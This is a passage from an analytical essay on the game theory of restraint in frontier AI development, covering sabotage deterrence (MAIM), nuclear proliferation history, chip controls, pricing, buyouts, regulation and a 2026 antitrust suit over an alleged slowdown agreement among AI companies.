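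This kind of restraint doesn't need patience, because it doesn't rest on future punishment. It does need leaders to hold the right beliefs and to expect the disaster while they still care about it. A president who would enjoy immediate credit for winning, and who expects any harm to come after leaving office, has a low C. Roussel and colleagues list the four-year US election cycle among the complications they leave out. They cite letters, polls and Biden's executive order as signs that governments take the danger more seriously, but Trump has since revoked the order, and in November he called the technology "almost completely good". In their model, someone still wins when both states pause, but does so safely, so the moratorium is a very careful race rather than a halt.

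### Punishment that arrives at once

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect voluntary pauses to work, because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would prohibit and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They propose deterrence by sabotage instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance would disable the rival's project before it finished. It would start with espionage, move on to covert tampering with training runs and then open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

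Such a threat could reach a player who ignores the future, because the punishment arrives in the same period as the offence. In the running game, suppose that sabotage takes d from the 5 that a lone pusher would earn. The discount factor needed for restraint falls from 1/2 to

(2 − d)/(4 − d)

With d = 1 it is 1/3, and with d = 2 it is zero, so even a government with a month left in office would hold back. Sabotage that either destroys the whole gain or does nothing has to succeed at least 40% of the time.

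Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, objected that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so the state would lose nothing by trying. The objection is strongest against a complete halt. If restraint leaves a state with useful AI and steady progress, as the payoff of 3 implies, the state has something to lose from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage would help even if a rival kept racing, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might avoid the riskiest methods.

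*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nobody could monitor the proposed red line, fully automated AI research, because developers approach it in small steps. Sabotage would also probably only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm seems to have damaged about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can restart a training run from a saved copy. MIRI, which favours an international halt to frontier development, would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see.

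Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also doubt that states could see enough of one another's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a rival months or years to respond, and that vague red lines can deter, as they do for attacks on power grids. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence has the advantage of slowing both sides, but warns that if projects became hard to hack, missiles would be the only option left and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

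The comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down at the finish. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. If the strike costs I, disarms the enemy with probability π, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs D, the prize has to be worth at least

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

With I = 1, D = 100 and an even chance (π) of disarming the enemy, the required prize is 102. A secure second strike makes π small and the required prize enormous. In the paper's model, the loser of a race to superintelligence has no second strike, so nothing comparable deters the winner. Sabotage therefore has to come before the race ends, when nobody is sure that the project is dangerous.

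Two RAND proposals would lower the stakes of the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. In the moratorium model, resilience lowers W, which makes a pause easier to sustain for every state, including those that join the race late.

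Sabotaging a small latecomer is easier and less likely to provoke a war than sabotage between the two great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep chips from reckless governments, because they do not trust those governments to respond rationally to threats. But a latecomer may also be an ally, and the United States is unlikely to attack a data centre in Abu Dhabi that its own companies use. Sabotage can also strengthen a weak state's resolve. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a determined weapons programme in secret.

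### Nuclear latecomers

Nuclear weapons offer the longest record of states joining a race after others have agreed on limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states could keep their weapons and all others were to forgo them. India refused to sign, objecting that it made the existing hierarchy permanent. Chinese commentators now make the same complaint about American plans to pace AI development.

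India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The punishment was late and mild. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the following year seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common export rules that made it harder for other states to follow India.

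India then waited 24 years before testing again. American satellites spotted its preparations in 1995, and the United States persuaded the government to call them off. A new government took office in March 1998 and tested in May, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was founded in response to India's first test, exempted India from its main restriction, allowing it to buy fuel and reactors without giving up its weapons. The shipping cartels similarly admitted some of the entrants they could not drive out.

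Most latecomers did not get that far. Counts vary with the definition, but about thirty states have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them:

| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Built weapons and kept them | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Built weapons and dismantled them | South Africa |
| Stopped a programme before building any | Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya and others |

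In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. India did not depend on the United States in this way, and the Emirates are closer to the position of South Korea and Taiwan than to India's. Because governments are short-lived, restraint is fragile, but a state that has been racing also gets a chance to stop. A new government brought India's second round of nuclear tests, but elected civilians wound down the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil in the 1980s, and F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's six bombs soon after he became president in 1989.

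The history of nuclear restraint is probably too encouraging a guide to AI. The five recognised nuclear powers went on building weapons while they asked others to abstain, so a latecomer could not hope to overtake them. Under AI pacing, the leaders would slow down, which could let latecomers catch up. A nuclear programme also takes years, needs materials that inspectors can weigh, and ends in an explosion that seismometers detect around the world. A government that adapts an open-weight model needs none of those materials, and other countries may not know it has succeeded until it announces the result.

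## Holding back a newcomer that future punishment cannot reach

A short-run player chooses its static best reply, so it changes course only if its payoff this period changes. In the running game, a developer that pushes while the others restrain gets 5 instead of 3. To hold it back, someone has to take more than 2 from it before the period ends, or offer it more than 2 for restraining. Suppose that an authority catches a pusher with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. The threat works only if

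pF > 2

To deter pushing, the fine F must exceed about 2.2 if the authority catches nine pushers in ten, 4 if it catches half, and 20 if it catches a tenth. A startup worth 10 cannot pay 20, so no fine would deter it if the authority catches only a tenth of pushers.

Late penalties also deter much less. The startup founders in the earlier example have an effective discount factor δ of 0.63, so they would give a fine that arrives three years later only a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, F then has to exceed 16 instead of 4. Sabotage is quick enough to satisfy the condition, but it risks war. Chip limits, release delays, low prices, purchases and laws are milder ways to change what a newcomer earns now.

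### Chips, cloud computing and copying

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can make pushing ahead expensive or impossible without having to catch anyone afterwards. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 that extended the controls to most of the world. The rule let close allies buy freely, capped most other countries at 50,000 advanced processors a year unless the buyers met strict security conditions, and effectively barred imports to China. The cap was half the number of processors xAI first installed in Memphis, so it would have held back a government that wanted to join the race late. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect.

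Chip limits do not affect processors that a newcomer already has, and they give a large country a reason to make its own chips. They are also least effective against developers that need few chips. Caputo argues that governments built their controls on the assumption that better models require ever larger pretraining runs. If developers can get the same improvement by having models reason longer when they answer, more companies can reach the frontier.

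Most startups rent their computing power, so a cloud company could stop one within days by cutting off its service. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have all invested in incumbents or are incumbents themselves. A cloud company that refuses a customer on its own usually breaks no American law, but rival AI developers that agreed to have a newcomer cut off would be organising a boycott. Courts have barely tested how far a supplier can go. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by users who said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. That case concerned an exclusive contract with an incumbent, not a refusal to serve a newcomer.

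The leaders can also make their own models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering the hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

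Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning protects programming work least, because the customer's own computer runs the tests and edits the files, so the customer sees every step the model takes. MiniMax, which concentrated on programming, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Chinese companies that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

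In the model of the gap between leaders and followers, halving the strength of fast following would increase the leaders' lead from 6 months towards 12, though it would reach only about 8.4 after a year. If the leaders slowed to half speed for a year once their lead had reached 12 months, they would end up 7.3 months ahead instead of 2.2. Even partly blocking copies would therefore make a slowdown much safer for the leaders. It may also lead followers to learn to manage without copies, as ByteDance has chosen to do.

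### Delayed releases and low prices

Leaders can withhold a model altogether for some months, so that followers have nothing new to learn from. This reduces what a newcomer that copies can earn now, but it helps a newcomer with its own methods, because customers compare a new model with those they can already buy. In the gap model, a six-month delay cut the leaders' public lead to 1.3 months, which such a startup might find a good time to enter. A delay therefore suits a market in which most newcomers copy, but there is too little evidence on how much followers borrow to tell whether this is true of the AI market.

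Low prices work against both kinds of newcomer if they need customers. Suppose a newcomer would spend 60 million dollars to build a model a few months behind the frontier. Before the model is out of date, it could sell 100 million units of work, at a cost of 50 cents each to deliver. At a price of 1.50 dollars per unit it makes 40 million dollars, and at 1 dollar it loses 10 million. The incumbents can keep it out by charging less than 1.10 dollars. They have already paid to develop their older models, so a low price only has to cover the cost of running them.

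An incumbent can keep its prices low without advancing the frontier, so low pricing is compatible with restraint in a way that racing is not. But it deters a newcomer only if the newcomer believes that prices will stay low after it enters. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1982 that a low price before entry deters a rational newcomer only if it reveals something about what will follow, such as that the incumbent's costs are low. An incumbent that has published a model's weights avoids this problem because it cannot raise the price again. OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and said that the larger one came close to the performance of o4-mini, which it had been selling since April.

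Low prices don't hold back a newcomer that doesn't depend on sales. DeepSeek had money from its founder's hedge fund, a government can use tax revenue, and an open-weight publisher already charges nothing. Cheap access to near-frontier models also spreads capabilities, which some supporters of restraint most want to prevent. American law is less of an obstacle. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1993, a rival that challenges low prices has to show that they were below cost and that the incumbent was likely to recover its losses later. But A and B would each have to set the price independently, because an agreement on prices is illegal even if the prices are low.

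### Buying a newcomer or admitting it

The incumbents can also pay the newcomer to stay out. In the entry game, the newcomer earns 2 by entering while A and B restrain, so it will stay out for slightly more than 2. If A and B split the payment, each keeps about 2, which is better than the 3 − x they get by tolerating entry whenever x is above 1. Paying the newcomer requires a δ of at least 2/3, the same as tolerating one that lowers each incumbent's payoff by 1.

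Payments attract more newcomers. If a second developer appears each period hoping for the same deal, A and B each pay 2 and keep 1, which is no more than they would get from racing. Eric Rasmusen's *Entry for Buyout* (1988) examines this incentive. An outright payment to stay out of a market is also illegal, so in practice incumbents buy the company or hire its people.

Buying a newcomer can restrain it more than paying it to hold back, because a purchase can give its founders a stake in later years. Founders who receive shares in the buyer that they cannot sell for four years will lose money if a race breaks out in the third year. Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Google's with Character both brought the founders into companies with far longer horizons than their startups had. But a price like the one Google paid for Character also gives other engineers a good reason to leave and start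 a company. Competition authorities may object as well. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, although it cleared the deal in September 2024.

To bring in a newcomer without buying it, the incumbents must offer a benefit that it enjoys now and loses as soon as it speeds up. They could share attack warnings, model weaknesses and testing methods. This information probably isn't worth 2 to a startup that needs a striking model by spring, though it might persuade one that is already nearly patient enough. None of this helps once an open-weight model is public, because its publisher can't withdraw it. A government that wants a model for security or prestige is also unlikely to accept a buyout, though it may accept protection or chips, as South Korea and Taiwan accepted American protection instead of nuclear weapons.

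### Laws that cover every developer

A law can cover newcomers that do not exist yet. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes and attacks Amodei's argument that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Amodei was writing about American companies, so he did not have DeepSeek or the Emirates in mind.

Two sets of rules for frontier developers were in force in late 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. Each violation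 carries a fine of up to 1 million dollars, less than xAI reportedly spent per hour in mid-2025.

Neither law limits how fast a developer may go, so a newcomer could comply with both and still train models as fast as its chips allowed. F is therefore zero for the choice between restraining and pushing. The laws might still help restraint indirectly if reports made under them let incumbents learn sooner that a developer has sped up.

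Coverage under both laws also depends on size. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's threshold is 10^26, the same as in Biden's revoked order. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that also had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the previous year. Outside estimates put the training of DeepSeek's V3 at about 3.4 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the European threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product by late 2025, would not have faced California's strictest duties however much computing power it used.

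Caputo expects such gaps to widen as developers find improvements outside pretraining. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but in his view regulators have relied on having only a few well-known companies to watch. An unknown team that adapts an open-weight model is easy to miss. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the maker's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Caputo proposes more transparency and monitoring of other inputs, including data and the computing power models use to answer.

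Capability thresholds would cover efficient newcomers, but only after somebody has tested the model. Open-weight models have to be tested before publication, since a later fine can't retrieve the weights. A rule requiring permission before large training runs or open releases would apply early enough, but it would give officials a veto over every newcomer. The United States had no federal law of either kind when Amodei asked for one again on 30 November. In October, a draft that Anthropic had been offering to members of Congress leaked, and thezvi, in *AI #191*, judged it weaker than a similar proposal called the FRONTIER Act.

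### A reputation for fighting newcomers

Each of these measures burdens someone every time a newcomer appears. A reputation for acting against newcomers might reduce that burden, if later ones stayed away because of what had happened to earlier ones. Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox (1978) gives a reason to doubt that they would. A chain has shops in 20 towns and faces one possible rival in each, in turn. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the chain more than sharing the town with it. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The backward reasoning that undoes restraint in a race with a known end then applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain fights none of them. Selten admitted that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

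Rasmusen considers incomplete information the most successful answer to the paradox. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, published this answer in 1982. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain will always fight, perhaps because its owner enjoys it. An ordinary chain then gains by fighting early, since each fight makes the rivals more likely to believe that it will always fight. Rivals who understand this stay out, at least until the end is near.

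Their result extends to the single-leader version of the AI game, although none of the four applied it there. A newcomer earns 2 if the leader tolerates it and loses 1 if the leader responds by racing in the same period, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a race is below two-thirds. If newcomers see a 1% chance that the leader always races against entrants, and the leader gains more from keeping one out than it loses in a round of racing, then by Kreps and Wilson's formula a newcomer stays out when at least eleven more will come after it. With 20 successive newcomers, the first nine would therefore stay out.

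Fudenberg and Levine found a more general result in another 1989 paper, *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. It gives the least that a patient player can secure against a succession of short-run players, in every equilibrium and without a fixed last period. The argument relies only on the newcomers' beliefs. A newcomer enters only if it thinks the leader is less than two-thirds likely to race. Each time one enters and the leader does race, later newcomers must raise their estimate that the leader is the fighting kind by at least half. If the estimate starts at 1%, this can happen at most eleven times before newcomers stop entering.

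Suppose the leader earns 3 when it restrains and nobody enters, and 1 when it races against an entrant. The worst case for it is eleven fights at the very start, so it can secure an average of at least

1 + 2δ¹¹

At δ = 0.99 the guaranteed payoff is about 2.79, close to the 3 the developer would like. At δ = 0.9 it is only 1.63, less than the 2 the developer could get by pushing all the time. The guarantee is worth having only when δ is above about 0.94, which requires more patience than most of the thresholds for restraint between incumbents.

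Such a reputation would deter a newcomer that has to earn its money from customers, can see how earlier entrants fared, and would suffer from the race before it was sold or closed. It would not deter a follower that copies the leaders, since a race gives it more to copy, or a newcomer that would push ahead whatever the incumbents did. The response also has to be fast, because a leader that needs nine months to train a competing model cannot deter a startup with six months of cash.

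Even where the threat worked, it would defeat the purpose of restraint. The leader might have to race eleven times before newcomers believed the threat. It would keep the capabilities it gained each time, and each race carries its own risk of disaster. With two incumbents, A and B, there is another danger, because B may not be able to tell whether A has sped up to punish a newcomer or to beat B.

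A leader could instead build a reputation for responding to new entrants by cutting prices or releasing a finished model it had held back, rather than by training a new one. Releasing a held-back model could spoil a newcomer's launch within days without advancing the leader's own frontier. But the leader would have to keep a model in reserve, and each release would give followers more to copy and spread capabilities that the leader had perhaps withheld for good reason. No developer has announced such a policy, and one that did would seem to confirm what critics say about the motives for pacing.

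### The charge that restraint protects the leaders

Several of the newcomers are among those critics. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the US broadcaster NPR that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its position. Alvaro Bedoya, the former trade commissioner, thinks a freeze could put ruinous pressure on smaller companies.

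Investors in startups had made a similar case before Amodei's essay. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. In a July 2026 conversation, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Horowitz defended open models as essential to security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would follow if a handful of labs came to dominate. His firm led Thinking Machines' $2 billion funding round, so it has money at stake in the newcomers, as Cohere and Perplexity do. That interest doesn't make the charge wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale didn't make its warnings wrong.

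Whether Frosst's objection is right depends on who slows down. If only the leaders do, the gap shrinks and newcomers gain. The objection applies to a blanket slowdown, which would hold every developer at its present distance from the front, and it applies more strongly to the measures against newcomers. Low prices, purchases and limits on chips hold back entrants by making entry less profitable, whether those entrants are reckless or careful.

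A law could avoid much of the problem by penalising any company that exceeds an agreed speed limit, without restricting entry. A careful newcomer could then catch up to the limit, and an incumbent that broke it would face the same penalty. The cost of complying would still weigh more on a small company, as The American Conservative objects. The magazine also complains that the proposed evaluators have ties to Anthropic, and says Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, 1 billion dollars over five years. Newcomers have reason to want evaluators that no incumbent pays.

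David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote on 13 September that if Anthropic and OpenAI really are the frontier, they can simply slow down, without Washington's permission or a cartel. In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he calls the two companies a duopoly whose lead, by their own account, is widening. He is in effect recommending tacit restraint, which would be good advice if both companies were patient and newcomers hurt them no more under restraint than in a race. Sacks assumes that rivals who "aren't even at the frontier" can be ignored, but that assumption is least safe after the leaders have slowed for a year or two.

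### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their main claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the three other companies publicly agreed with it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also trace the coordination back to the employees' July letter.

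The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask for regulation or an exemption. They object to the companies making a private agreement instead. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, added that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety by private agreement, so the suit does not assume the technology is harmless.

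The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate its part of the case from the other defendants' and take it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement.

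An agreement will probably be the hardest thing to prove. American courts have long allowed rivals to match each other's conduct if each decides for itself, and since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to allege facts beyond parallel behaviour that point to an agreement. Strictly tacit restraint is therefore lawful. Public statements make it easier to challenge in court, especially if they are conditional. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same reads like an offer, whereas its November delay, which it explained by its own standards, does not. But the conditional pledge is more useful for encouraging restraint, because it shows rivals what they would lose by pushing ahead.

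Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. According to Fortune, Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

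Officials were unsympathetic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

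The officials have in mind the sharing of technical warnings. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies about sharing information on cyberattacks, and the government could issue something similar for AI. An agreement on the pace of development or the timing of releases is much closer to a cartel's limit on output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection for such an agreement in existing law. Agency guidance would not stop private suits, since it binds only the agencies' decisions about whom to prosecute.

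The law therefore lets A and B do separately most of what they may not do together. Each can slow down, delay a model, cut its prices or refuse to sell to a copyist for its own reasons. They may not agree on which newcomers to deny computing power, or how low to keep a price. If they need each other's help to keep a newcomer out, only a government can lawfully arrange it, and in late 2026 the American government was unwilling to.
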